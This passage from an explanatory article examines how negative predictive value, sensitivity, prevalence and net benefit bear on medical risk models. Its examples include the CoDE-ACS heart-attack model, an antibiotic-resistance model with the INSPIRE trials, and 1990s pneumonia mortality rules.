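| NPV (95% confidence interval) | 99.6% (99.4% to 99.7%) | 99.7% (99.5% to 99.8%) |
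| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 97.9% (97.6% to 98.2%) | 98.3% (97.8% to 98.6%) |

CoDE-ACS labelled more than twice as many patients low risk at almost the same NPV. After a second troponin test for patients with intermediate scores, the share rose to 72% and the NPV stayed at 99.6%. (The figures for the fixed threshold do not fit together. The NPV implies about 8 missed heart attacks and the sensitivity about 22. If 22 is correct, the NPV would be 99.2%, lower than the model's.)

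Doudesis and colleagues also used a cautious version of the fixed threshold, applying it only to patients whose ECG showed no sign of reduced blood flow and whose pain had begun more than three hours before the test. Scottish hospitals already use a looser version, so they might gain less from the model than the increase from 27% to 61% suggests.

A sensitivity of 97.9% means that CoDE-ACS missed about 27 of the 1,299 heart attacks. But 1,032 of the patients with heart attacks had a raised troponin on arrival, and no doctor would have sent them home after a single test. Doctors could have considered sending home only the 8,664 patients with a normal first result, 267 of whom had heart attacks. If all 27 misses came from this group, as seems likely, the model missed 10% of the group's heart attacks, which matches its 90% sensitivity in the training data.

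Patients labelled low risk had about 3% of the average risk in the whole study population, but about 14% of the risk of other patients whose first troponin was normal. The label adds less than the first comparison suggests because the normal troponin result had already ruled out most of the risk. A fall to 14% is still a large reduction, and much better than the sepsis model's.

The NPV barely changed with prevalence. The last two rows of the table show subsets of the main validation group that had the measurements needed for comparisons with other methods.

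| Patients | Prevalence | No-skill NPV | Share labelled low risk | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,571 in a separate US study | 4% | 96% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 10,286 in the main validation | 13% | 87% | 61% | 99.6% |
| 5,634 with a second test at one hour | 14% | 86% | 57% | 99.7% |
| 2,271 with a second test at three hours | 16% | 84% | 51% | 99.6% |

Cardiac death rates rose with the score. Within 30 days, 0.1% of low-risk patients had died of a cardiac cause, compared with 0.5% of patients with intermediate scores and 1.8% with high scores. After one year, the figures were 0.3%, 2.8% and 4.2%. The low-risk group still accounted for about one in eight of the cardiac deaths in that year because it was so large. Doctors treated all these patients without seeing the score, so these are death rates under ordinary care.

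Doudesis and colleagues counted only heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery or a failed stent. Another 301 patients had a type 2 heart attack, in which a different illness, such as severe anaemia, deprives the heart of oxygen. If the model labelled any of these patients low risk, they counted as true negatives, although they may have needed hospital care. The model also works with only one manufacturer's troponin test, and most of the patients were white.

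### Why a target NPV needs a sensitivity floor

Like the American polyp standard, a 99.5% NPV target becomes easier to meet as the condition becomes rarer. If a model labels 6,000 of 10,000 patients low risk, the target allows 30 missed heart attacks, regardless of how many of the 10,000 had one.

| Prevalence | Heart attacks | Misses allowed | Lowest sensitivity that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
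| 13% | 1,300 | 30 | 97.7% |
| 4% | 400 | 30 | 92.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 40% |

In the last row, labels assigned at random would meet the target. A hospital that assessed more people with mild symptoms would be further down the table, where Doudesis and colleagues' minimum sensitivity of 90% becomes the stricter requirement.

NPV can be high even when sensitivity is much lower, as in a Dutch trial of testing patients before they reach hospital. *Pre-hospital rule-out of non-ST-segment elevation acute coronary syndrome by a single troponin* reports an NPV of 98.3% for major cardiac events within a year but a sensitivity of 68.2%, because 7 of the 22 patients with events had not gone straight to hospital. Some of those events may have been new problems that no test on the day could have found. The comparison group, assessed in emergency departments, had a similar sensitivity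 of 66.7%.

### Why it also needs a confidence limit

Under the rule of three, a study needs 600 low-risk patients with no misses to meet the 0.5% limit, and 3,000 to meet the 0.1% limit that some doctors want. A study that records any misses needs more patients.

CoDE-ACS met its target only on the point estimate. In the main validation, the lower limit for the NPV was 99.4%, so the data are compatible with a residual risk as high as 0.6%. In the US study, the model missed one heart attack among roughly 770 low-risk patients. That gives an NPV of 99.9%, but with so few patients, the data are also compatible with a residual risk of up to about 0.7%.

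The published intervals for sensitivity also look too narrow. In the US study, the model missed one of 64 heart attacks. The paper gives an interval of 97.7% to 98.9%, but with only 64 cases it should run from about 92% to nearly 100%. The published interval fits a calculation that used all 1,571 patients, including those without heart attacks. The main validation seems to have the same problem. Its interval should be about 97.0% to 98.6%.

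A hospital could set a stricter threshold, a score below 2, at which CoDE-ACS labelled 50% of patients low risk with an NPV of 99.7% and a sensitivity of 98.8%. The published lower limit for the NPV is 99.6%, though counting only the low-risk patients puts it nearer 99.5%. About 1,100 more patients would need further testing, which would find about 11 more heart attacks, so their risk was roughly 1%, more than twice the average of the low-risk group they had belonged to. By the 2% test threshold they should go home, but a hospital that needs only to take a second blood sample might reasonably keep them.

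### An established method with a higher NPV

European guidelines already recommend an algorithm that uses troponin on arrival and, if necessary, again after one hour. Kraler, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Acute coronary syndromes*, object that its NPV was nominally higher than that of CoDE-ACS, which raises concerns about safety. (Christian Mueller is also an author of the CoDE-ACS study.)

Among the 5,634 patients who had a second test at one hour, the established algorithm labelled 27% low risk from the first test alone, with an NPV of 99.9% (99.8% to 100%). CoDE-ACS, also using only the first test, labelled 57% low risk, with an NPV of 99.7% (99.5% to 99.8%). CoDE-ACS therefore missed about three heart attacks per 1,000 patients it labelled low risk, compared with about one per 1,000 for the algorithm. Because it also labelled more patients low risk, it missed about ten heart attacks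 in total, compared with one or two for the algorithm.

In return, CoDE-ACS cleared about 1,700 more patients on the first test, or roughly 200 for each extra heart attack missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what would otherwise have happened to those 200. If they would have had a second blood test an hour later and gone home, the objection is strong, because the model saves little and the second test might have caught the heart attack. But in a crowded department, the wait can be many hours, and Doudesis and colleagues cite studies in which a fifth to a third of patients did not get their troponin tests as the protocol required. In such departments, a method that needs only one test may work better than a more accurate method that staff cannot follow.

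### HiSTORIC: sending patients home on a low troponin

The HiSTORIC trial (Anand et al.) tested early discharge without machine learning. It included 31,492 patients at seven Scottish hospitals between 2014 and 2016. All had a suspected heart attack and a normal troponin on arrival, which makes them the patients for whom a low-risk label matters.

All the hospitals began with the old approach, in which patients who arrived early had a second troponin test 6 to 12 hours after symptoms began. The hospitals switched to the new approach at randomly assigned times, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Under the new approach, doctors ruled out a heart attack if the first troponin was below 5 ng/L, unless symptoms had begun within the previous two hours. Everyone else had a second test three hours after arrival.

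The average stay fell from 10.1 to 6.8 hours, and the share of patients who went home directly from the emergency department rose from 50% to 71%. The results for heart attacks and cardiac deaths after discharge are harder to interpret.

| | Old approach | New approach | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, all patients | 0.39% | 0.33% | 1.97 (0.95 to 4.08) |
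| 30 days, same calendar months | 0.50% | 0.24% | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.80) |
| One year, all patients | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.02 (0.74 to 1.40) |
| One year, same calendar months | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.71) |

Events became less common under the new approach, yet the main analysis suggests that the odds of an event within 30 days may have doubled. That analysis tried to separate the effect of the new approach from changes that would have happened anyway, but it had little data for this because the hospitals all switched within six months. *Divergent confidence intervals among pre-specified analyses in the HiSTORIC stepped wedge trial* explains that the switch was quick because staff worked at several hospitals, and running two approaches side by side for longer seemed unsafe. The analysis of matching calendar months, which ignores long-term trends, gives the opposite result.

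The trial failed its non-inferiority test at 30 days because the upper limit for the increase in risk was 0.70 percentage points, above the margin of 0.50. Even that margin was generous. It was larger than the whole 30-day event rate under the old approach, so a method that doubled the rate could have passed.

The one-year results are more reassuring, with 703 events instead of 113. *Safety of Using Risk Stratification Along With High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2025), a later analysis of the same trial, looked separately at patients whose first troponin was below 5 ng/L. The proportion sent home directly rose from 62% to 83%, and the proportion of those sent home who had a heart attack or cardiac death within a year fell from 0.6% to 0.3%. Healthier patients may explain some of the fall, since 26% of all patients in the trial had known coronary disease before the change and 21% did afterwards.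 But there is no sign in these results that discharging many more low-risk patients harmed them.

Two Australian trials also tested faster assessment without machine learning. ReachMD reports that in LEGEND, at four emergency departments, patients with a troponin of 2 ng/L or less stayed 3.6 hours less under the new approach, with no difference in 30-day events. In RAPID-TnT, which compared one-hour and three-hour approaches in 3,378 patients, the faster approach was non-inferior at 30 days. After a year, however, patients with low troponin levels had more deaths or heart attacks in the faster group. The American College of Cardiology's *Rapid Assessment of Possible ACS in the Emergency Department With High-Sensitivity Troponin* (2019) says this deserves further study. One possible explanation is that patients who leave sooner miss out on heart tests and preventive drugs, which an NPV for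 heart attacks on the day would not measure.

### RAPIDx AI: help with raised troponin results

RAPIDx AI, the largest trial of AI for suspected heart attacks, randomly assigned 12 South Australian hospitals to usual care or to software that helps doctors interpret troponin results. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports that the trial enrolled 14,131 patients, but its main analysis covered only the 3,029 with a raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause. The software estimated whether these patients had a blocked artery or some other cause of heart damage. Few of them would be candidates for early discharge, so the main analysis did not test whether low-risk patients can safely be sent home.

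Within six months, 26.0% of patients at hospitals using the AI software and 26.4% at the other hospitals had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14), so the software did not measurably improve these outcomes.

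The software reduced care for patients it did not classify as having a blocked artery. In the AI hospitals, 5.2% of these patients had an invasive X-ray of the coronary arteries, compared with 9.4% elsewhere. Outcomes were not worse overall.

The trial also followed patients who went home directly from the emergency department. Within 30 days, 0.86% of them had died or had a heart attack in the AI hospitals and 1.1% in the others, which met the non-inferiority criterion. Judging by these figures, about 64% of patients went home directly with AI and 63% without. The software did not make discharge less safe, but it hardly increased discharges, so the trial provides little evidence about sending more people home. The 1.1% rate under usual care, which includes deaths from any cause, shows that ordinary practice does not meet the standard of 1 in 1,000 that many doctors say they want.

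### No trial yet of discharge based on CoDE-ACS

When the CoDE-ACS study appeared in 2023, The Herald reported plans for trials to test whether the model could help doctors identify patients who were safe to send home. No results from such a trial appear to have been published by late 2026. *CoDE-ACS*, a page from Edinburgh Innovations, the University of Edinburgh's commercial arm, describes work to turn the model into a regulated medical device. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review from October 2026, still relies on the 2023 validation.

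Rival models have similar gaps in their evidence. In *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, Tomala and Kłaczyński (2026) found no prospective study comparing CoDE-ACS with two of these models, MI3 and ARTEMIS-POC, and no trial showing that AI-guided care reduces deaths or repeat heart attacks. They note that the 2023 European guidelines mention such models but do not formally recommend them.

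HiSTORIC makes it plausible that hospitals could use CoDE-ACS safely, but the model would also send home patients whom a fixed threshold would keep for more tests. A trial would have to be large to show that these patients are safe by the field's standard. If the true residual risk below a score of 3 is 0.43%, as in the validation, researchers would need to follow about 40,000 low-risk patients to show that it is under 0.5%. For scores below 2, where the risk was about 0.3%, around 5,500 patients would be enough.

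## Choosing narrower antibiotics: weighing missed infections against spared treatment

Giving a patient an unnecessarily powerful antibiotic also affects other people, because each course helps resistant bacteria to spread, whereas an unnecessary night in hospital for chest pain mainly affects the patient. Doctors who want to use fewer of these drugs have to decide how many missed infections they would accept in return, and they can't get that number from an NPV.

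Many infections of the urinary tract, abdomen and blood come from gut bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella*. Some strains make extended-spectrum beta-lactamases (ESBLs), enzymes that break down most penicillins and cephalosporins, which are common first treatments. Carbapenems, which are broader antibiotics, usually still work against these strains. But using them widely favours bacteria that resist carbapenems too, and infections with those bacteria have death rates above 40%.

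A laboratory tests bacteria for resistance by growing them from a patient's sample and exposing them to different antibiotics. This takes two to three days, and doctors have to choose an antibiotic before the result arrives. If the drug is too narrow, a resistant infection goes without effective treatment for those days. Giving every patient a carbapenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, means most of them get a broader drug than they need.

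### A model that predicts resistance before the result

*Machine Learning for Pre-Culture ESBL Risk Stratification to Guide Empiric Antibiotic Selection* (Kuruvikkattil, Pulavarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to help with this choice. The study used 132,955 cultures from 72,217 patients at 12 hospitals in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham health system. The model uses gradient-boosted trees and 45 facts available when a doctor orders the culture, such as earlier culture results, recent antibiotics and the type of ward. It predicts whether the bacteria will resist at least one of four antibiotics that ESBLs often make ineffective. Its AUROC was 0.763 on 26,369 cultures from patients who were not in the training data.

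| | Resistant | Not resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 3,263 | 14,639 | 17,902 |
| Labelled low risk | 359 | 8,108 | 8,467 |

Sensitivity was 90.1%, specificity 35.6% and NPV 95.8%. Because 13.7% of the cultures were resistant, random labels would have had an NPV of 86.3%. Cultures labelled low risk were resistant about 31% as often as cultures overall. Of every 1,000 cultures, the model labelled 321 low risk, and 14 of those were resistant.

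All these figures come from cultures that grew bacteria of this one family. A doctor ordering a culture doesn't yet know whether it will grow anything, so the prevalence among all patients who have a culture taken would probably be lower.

### Net benefit: counting misses and spared courses together

Kuruvikkattil and colleagues set the threshold at a predicted risk of 6.8%. A doctor who gives carbapenems above that risk and narrower drugs below it must consider the two choices equally good for patients at exactly 6.8%. Of 1,000 such patients, 68 need a carbapenem and 932 don't, so the doctor must consider 68 missed infections as bad as 932 unnecessary courses. One missed infection therefore counts as much as 13.7 unnecessary courses (932 / 68). The test threshold for chest pain is based on the same reasoning.

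With that weight, the misses can be subtracted from the courses spared. Compared with giving everyone a broad-spectrum drug, following the model spares 307 unnecessary courses per 1,000 cultures and misses 13.6 resistant infections:

307 − (13.6 × 13.7) = 121 courses spared per 1,000, after allowing for the misses

This is the net figure that Kuruvikkattil and colleagues report. The same sum can be rearranged to show what NPV contributes:

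net courses spared = number labelled low risk × (1 − residual risk / threshold)

With 321 cultures labelled low risk, a residual risk of 4.24% and a threshold of 6.8%, this again gives 121. The result is positive whenever the residual risk is below the threshold, so following the label beats treating everyone whenever the NPV is above 93.2%. The size of the benefit also depends on how many patients get the label.

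Researchers more often report net benefit in terms of infections treated:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

N is the number of patients. A decision curve plots this value across a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. In the table, the values for the model and for treating everyone at thresholds of 10% and 15% are published, and the rest are calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows the values for treating only patients with an earlier ESBL infection or colonisation on record, a simple rule that needs no model.

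| Threshold | Weight of one miss | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Follow the model | Treat if earlier ESBL on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 13.7 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.015 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.033 |

A net benefit of 0.083 is equivalent to treating 83 resistant infections per 1,000 cultures with no unnecessary courses. The model has the highest net benefit in every row and clearly improves on the simple rule. At the 6.8% threshold, though, its net benefit is only 0.009 higher than that of treating everyone. The 121 spared courses are this same difference in other units.

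Treating everyone is also an unrealistic comparison. Nearly half the cultures came from outpatients, and probably few of those patients would have received a carbapenem. If doctors would have given a broad-spectrum drug to only half of the low-risk patients, chosen without regard to risk, using the model would spare about 154 unnecessary courses and cause about 7 misses. The net gain would fall to about 60 courses per 1,000.

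### Where the weight of 13.7 came from

Kuruvikkattil and colleagues chose the threshold because it caught at least 90% of resistant cultures. That threshold implies that one missed infection is as bad as 13.7 unnecessary courses, but they do not argue for this weight separately. They take the 90% from the antibiogram, a table showing how often each antibiotic works against the bacteria cultured at a hospital. By convention, doctors accept a drug for use before culture results if at least 90% of the bacteria are susceptible to it.

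The analogy is weak. The antibiogram convention limits the share of treated patients whose bacteria resist the drug. Its nearest equivalent here is an NPV of 90%, but the researchers applied the convention to sensitivity. Although all three thresholds in the paper have an NPV above 90%, they lead to very different policies.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | NPV | Labelled low risk, per 1,000 | Resistant among them | Weight of one miss |
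|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 90.1% | 95.8% | 321 | 14 | 13.7 |
| 16.5% | 57.0% | 92.1% | 749 | 59 | 5.1 |
| 22.7% | 45.6% | 91.2% | 846 | 75 | 3.4 |

A hospital that followed the antibiogram convention could therefore choose the last row and miss more than half of the resistant infections.

Van Calster and colleagues object to sensitivity targets in general. They say that requiring at least 90% sensitivity "seems reasonable at face value" but has no basis in decision analysis. The same target can lead to very different thresholds, depending on prevalence and specificity, and so to very different weights for a miss. They recommend starting with the medical consequences of each kind of error and asking clinicians what range of thresholds is reasonable. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary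 extensive operations to treat one cancer properly, while a 40% threshold means accepting only 1.5.

Kuruvikkattil and colleagues write that doctors typically decide about carbapenems at thresholds between 5% and 20%, which correspond to weights of 19 and 4. If the model's label stays the same, the net saving is about 49 courses per 1,000 at a weight of 19 and 253 at a weight of 4. The saving disappears at a weight of about 23. A doctor who gives a missed resistant infection a higher weight than that would do better to give everyone the broader drug than to follow this label.

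A single weight is also hard to defend when the infections differ so much in severity. The wrong drug for a mild bladder infection may mean a few more days of symptoms and a change of prescription, whereas a delay in effective treatment for a bloodstream infection can be fatal.

NPV does not account for the harms of false negatives and false positives, so Van Calster and colleagues want it reported only alongside a measure such as net benefit. They also warn that poor calibration can make a model harmful, meaning that its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or no one.

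The ESBL model's raw scores overstated risk because the researchers had made each resistant culture count about six times as much as a non-resistant one during training, to compensate for resistance being less common. The scores averaged 41%, although only 14% of cultures were resistant. A raw score of roughly 30% corresponded to a true risk of 6.8%, so a hospital that applied the 6.8% threshold to raw scores would have labelled very few patients low risk. The researchers corrected the scores before calculating net benefit. They also found that the weighting was unnecessary, because a model trained without it ranked patients equally well and its scores were well calibrated without correction.

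### Moving the NPV to blood and respiratory cultures

Urine made up 89% of the cultures, so the published NPV mostly describes urine. Resistance was about twice as common in blood cultures as in urine, and more common still in respiratory cultures. The table applies the overall sensitivity of 90.1% and specificity of 35.6% to each type of sample, and the last two columns also use the weight of 13.7. The prevalences in the table are study results, and the other values are calculated.

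| Sample | Prevalence | No-skill NPV | NPV | Misses per 1,000 | Net courses spared per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | 12.2% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 12 | 147 |
| Blood | 23.3% | 76.7% | 92.2% | 23 | −43 |
| Respiratory | 30.8% | 69.2% | 89.0% | 30 | −172 |

On these assumptions, using the model for blood and respiratory cultures would do more harm than good compared with treating everyone, because the residual risks of 7.8% and 11% would exceed the 6.8% threshold.

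However, the model's accuracy varied by sample, with an AUROC of 0.745 for urine, 0.789 for blood and 0.792 for respiratory cultures. Patients who need a blood culture are often sicker, and the model already uses their ward and earlier treatment, so it probably gives them higher scores and labels fewer of them low risk. If its scores are accurate for blood cultures, patients below the threshold have an average risk under 6.8%, so the NPV would be above 93.2%. The researchers report calibration only for the test set as a whole, so a hospital would need to check it separately for each type of sample.

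The fixed-accuracy calculation is more appropriate when prevalence differs for reasons the model cannot detect. Suppose resistant bacteria are more widespread in a hospital's region, so that every patient's odds of resistance are twice as high as in Boston, but the records and scores look the same. Prevalence rises from 13.7% to 24%, and the residual risk rises from 4.2% to 8.1%. A patient with a score of 6.8% has an actual risk of 12.7%. To keep the same policy, the hospital would have to lower its score threshold to 3.5%.

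Resistance can also rise over time at the same hospital. Kuruvikkattil and colleagues could not test for this because the database shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy. They say any new hospital must validate and recalibrate the model on its own patients before using it, and recalibrate it periodically afterwards.

### The patients it misses

Most of the 359 missed cultures came from patients with little recorded history of resistance or antibiotic treatment, not from the most complicated patients. The paper gives the percentage of missed and caught cultures with each characteristic, so readers can calculate the share missed in each group.

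| Resistant cultures from | Number | Missed | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an earlier ESBL on record | 1,374 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Patients without one | 2,248 | 355 | 16% |
| Patients with a history of multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1,990 | 13 | 0.7% |
| Patients without one | 1,632 | 346 | 21% |
| Outpatients | 1,210 | 228 | 19% |
| All other settings | 2,412 | 131 | 5% |

The model's overall sensitivity of 90% combines results from two groups. It detects nearly all resistant infections in patients whose records already contain a warning, but misses about one in six in everyone else. The model would be most useful for this second group, because a doctor who sees an earlier ESBL infection in the notes hardly needs a model to suspect another.

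The overall NPV does not show this because it describes only the patients labelled low risk. Nearly all of them have no earlier ESBL on record, so the NPV for patients without one must be close to the overall 95.8%. But the average risk in this group was lower to begin with, at 10.1% compared with 13.7% for all patients. A low-risk label therefore leaves these patients with at least 41% of their group's average risk, compared with 31% across all patients. The AUROC in this group is 0.696.

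Patients with empty records can also differ in risk. One may never have carried resistant bacteria, while another may have picked them up while travelling or been treated for them at a hospital that uses a different records system. The model can give both the same low score because neither has any recorded history of resistance. A 4.2% average may therefore combine a very low risk for the first patient with a much higher one for the second. A doctor can distinguish them by asking about travel and recent care elsewhere.

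The model uses a neighbourhood deprivation score, which raises a question of fairness and was missing for 43% of cultures. Kuruvikkattil and colleagues recommend leaving the score out at the bedside so that a patient's address does not influence treatment. Doing so lowers the AUROC from 0.763 to 0.743. The published NPV of 95.8% is for the version with the score, so the version they recommend would need its own threshold and NPV.

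The researchers also say that a low-risk label should guide a switch to narrower drugs only outside intensive care, and that doctors should never use it to withhold broader drugs from patients who are in intensive care or have sepsis or a suspected bloodstream infection. They describe the model as most accurate in blood and respiratory cultures, where the choice of a carbapenem matters most. But under their limits, doctors can't use that accuracy to justify a narrower drug for a suspected bloodstream infection.

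### INSPIRE: what happened when doctors used narrower drugs

No trial has yet tested the ESBL model, but four randomised trials called INSPIRE tested a similar idea for pneumonia and for urinary, skin and abdominal infections. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) summarises their shared design. The trials included 580,446 patients at hospitals run by HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. The pneumonia and urinary trials involved 59 hospitals, and the skin and abdominal trials involved 92.

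The researchers randomised whole hospitals to routine efforts to limit antibiotics or to those efforts plus a computer prompt and extra education and feedback for doctors. The prompt could appear when a doctor outside intensive care ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, such as a carbapenem or another drug used against resistant bacteria, in the first three days of a patient's stay. Software estimated the patient's risk of having the bacteria the drug was meant to cover, using decision trees with more than 60 variables, including how common those bacteria were at that hospital. If the risk was below 10%, the prompt recommended a standard drug. The doctor could accept the recommendation with one click or override it.

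A 10% threshold implies that one missed resistant infection is as bad as nine unnecessary courses, which puts less weight on missed infections than the ESBL model does. The trials could test whether acting on the 10% threshold was safe.

In April 2025, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues published the two newest trials, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection*. Both compared each group's 2023 results with its 2019 results. They measured antibiotic use in days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, counting a day on which a patient took two of the drugs as two days of treatment.

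| | Abdominal infection | Skin infection |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 198,480 | 118,562 |
| Extended-spectrum use with prompts, 2019 and 2023 | 519, then 350 | 496, then 359 |
| Extended-spectrum use with routine care, 2019 and 2023 | 519, then 500 | 512, then 489 |
| Rate ratio for use (95% confidence interval) | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.71) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.79) |
| Hazard ratio for discharge (90% interval) | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.06) | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04) |
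| Hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care (90% interval) | 1.10 (0.99 to 1.23) | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.31) |

The prompts and education cut extended-spectrum antibiotic use by 35% in abdominal infections and 28% in skin infections. The safety results are less conclusive than the papers' summaries suggest. Neither trial showed non-inferiority for intensive care transfers, because the interval extended well above the 1.10 limit in both, yet both papers conclude that antibiotic use fell without an increase in transfers. For length of stay, the interval had to stay above 0.98, which it did in the abdominal trial but not in the skin trial.

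The main analyses also left out patients who moved to intensive care within two days of admission, a period when an ineffective antibiotic might do some of its harm. Adding back those who moved after the first day left the results almost unchanged.

A rough calculation suggests that the prompts did not cause many transfers to intensive care. In the abdominal trial, the share of patients who received any extended-spectrum drug fell by 10 percentage points in the prompt hospitals and rose by 2 in the others, so the programme spared about 125 patients per 1,000 from these drugs. About 2% of all patients had a culture that grew bacteria requiring such a drug, so perhaps two or three of those 125 had a resistant infection and received a narrower drug because of the programme. A hazard ratio of 1.10 corresponds to about three extra transfers per 1,000, and the prompts could explain these only if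 nearly all of those two or three patients went to intensive care. Cultures don't detect every resistant infection, but chance or other changes at the hospitals seem a more likely explanation.

The earlier trials had similar results. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024), patients stayed an average of 6.5 days with prompts and 6.3 days without, a difference that was not significant. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, 2024) also reports lower use of broad-spectrum antibiotics with no change in length of stay or time to intensive care. *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* (CIDRAP) describes a later analysis of all four trials, in which the reduction lasted beyond the first three days.

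The INSPIRE software labelled more than 98% of patients with abdominal infections low risk, and fewer than 2% of those later had a resistant culture. Random labels would have had almost the same NPV, because only about 2% of all the patients had a resistant culture. The NPV still supported narrower antibiotics, since the average patient's risk was already far below the 10% threshold. Yet about half the patients were getting extended-spectrum drugs. The software was meant to identify the few high-risk patients and show doctors that the rest were at low risk.

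Doctors seem to have learned this general lesson as well as responding to individual prompts. When the prompt appeared in the abdominal trial, they switched to a standard drug only 12% of the time. Much of the reduction came from doctors who chose a standard drug from the start and so never saw the prompt. The trial cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the education and feedback, although the researchers think the speed of the change suggests the prompts were responsible.

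The lesson may not hold where resistance is common. The researchers note that community hospitals may have less resistance than others, though they suggest a threshold above 10% might have been just as safe. The patients with cancer are a harder test. Gohil and colleagues analysed 36,861 of them across the four trials and found that the programme cut extended-spectrum antibiotic use by 17% to 27%, with similar rates of intensive care transfer, readmission and death. Among those with urinary infections, the software labelled more than 93% low risk, and up to 9% of that group grew ESBL-producing or similarly resistant bacteria. That rate is close to the 10% limit and about the same as the rate among all the cancer patients with urinary infections who had cultures.

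## Pneumonia: when low risk is the result of the care received

Survival from pneumonia depends partly on the care a patient gets, unlike the result of a urine culture taken before treatment, which is the same whichever antibiotic the doctor then chooses. A model trained on hospital records can therefore label patients low risk because of the treatment that a hospital hopes to withdraw. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that looked for pneumonia patients who could stay at home.

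### The search for patients who could stay at home

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) report in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that pneumonia caused over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost more than $3 billion. They were part of the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh, whose goal was to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home.

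The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. For each patient, they had about 46 findings, such as age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray results, and knew whether the patient died in hospital. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 451 (10.4%) died.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods, which learned readable rules. For example, one rule labelled patients low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. A second program then chose which rules to keep. The researchers specified how many times worse it was to give a low-risk label to a patient who died than a high-risk label to a survivor, and the program searched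 for the set of rules with the lowest total penalty. The table shows four of the sets.

| Cost of one missed death | Share labelled low risk | Deaths labelled low risk (of 451) | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 | 97.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 | 99.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 | 99.7% | 16.9% |

The project's clinicians wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low risk to survive. The rules in the third row met this target, as 1,506 of the 1,521 patients they labelled low risk survived.

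Ambrosino and colleagues report this 99% as "positive predictive value" because they were searching for low-risk patients and so made "low risk" the positive class. Their NPV column covers the patients labelled high risk.

The result looks strong compared with the earlier cases. The rules missed 3.3% of the deaths, whereas the sepsis model missed 40% of cases. Random labels would have had an NPV of 89.6%, and the low-risk patients had less than a tenth of the average risk. The low-risk group was also large enough to estimate the residual risk fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that were correct, would have been a poor guide, because the most accurate rules labelled nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died.

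The choice of method made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, including logistic regression and a neural network. When each model labelled about 30% of patients low risk, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died, and the models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other.

### Every patient in the data was in hospital

Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their rules. Doctors had admitted every patient in the database, so the rules predict who survives in hospital. Using them to send people home assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. Cooper and colleagues state the same assumption and say they needed it for practical reasons.

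The best data for prediction would come from a trial that randomly assigned all kinds of pneumonia patients to home or hospital, but the researchers rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They planned to study records of patients whom doctors had treated at home. Such records help, but doctors choose who goes home, and those patients may be healthier in ways the records don't show.

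Another problem is that the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor in the emergency department has to decide before most of those hours have passed, so the same rules might work less well then.

### Asthma appeared to protect patients

The rule-learning program also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the care these patients received. Hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

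A model that learned this pattern would have described past patients correctly. But a hospital that used it to choose patients for home treatment would have been more likely to send home people with asthma, who would then have lost the intensive care that kept their risk low.

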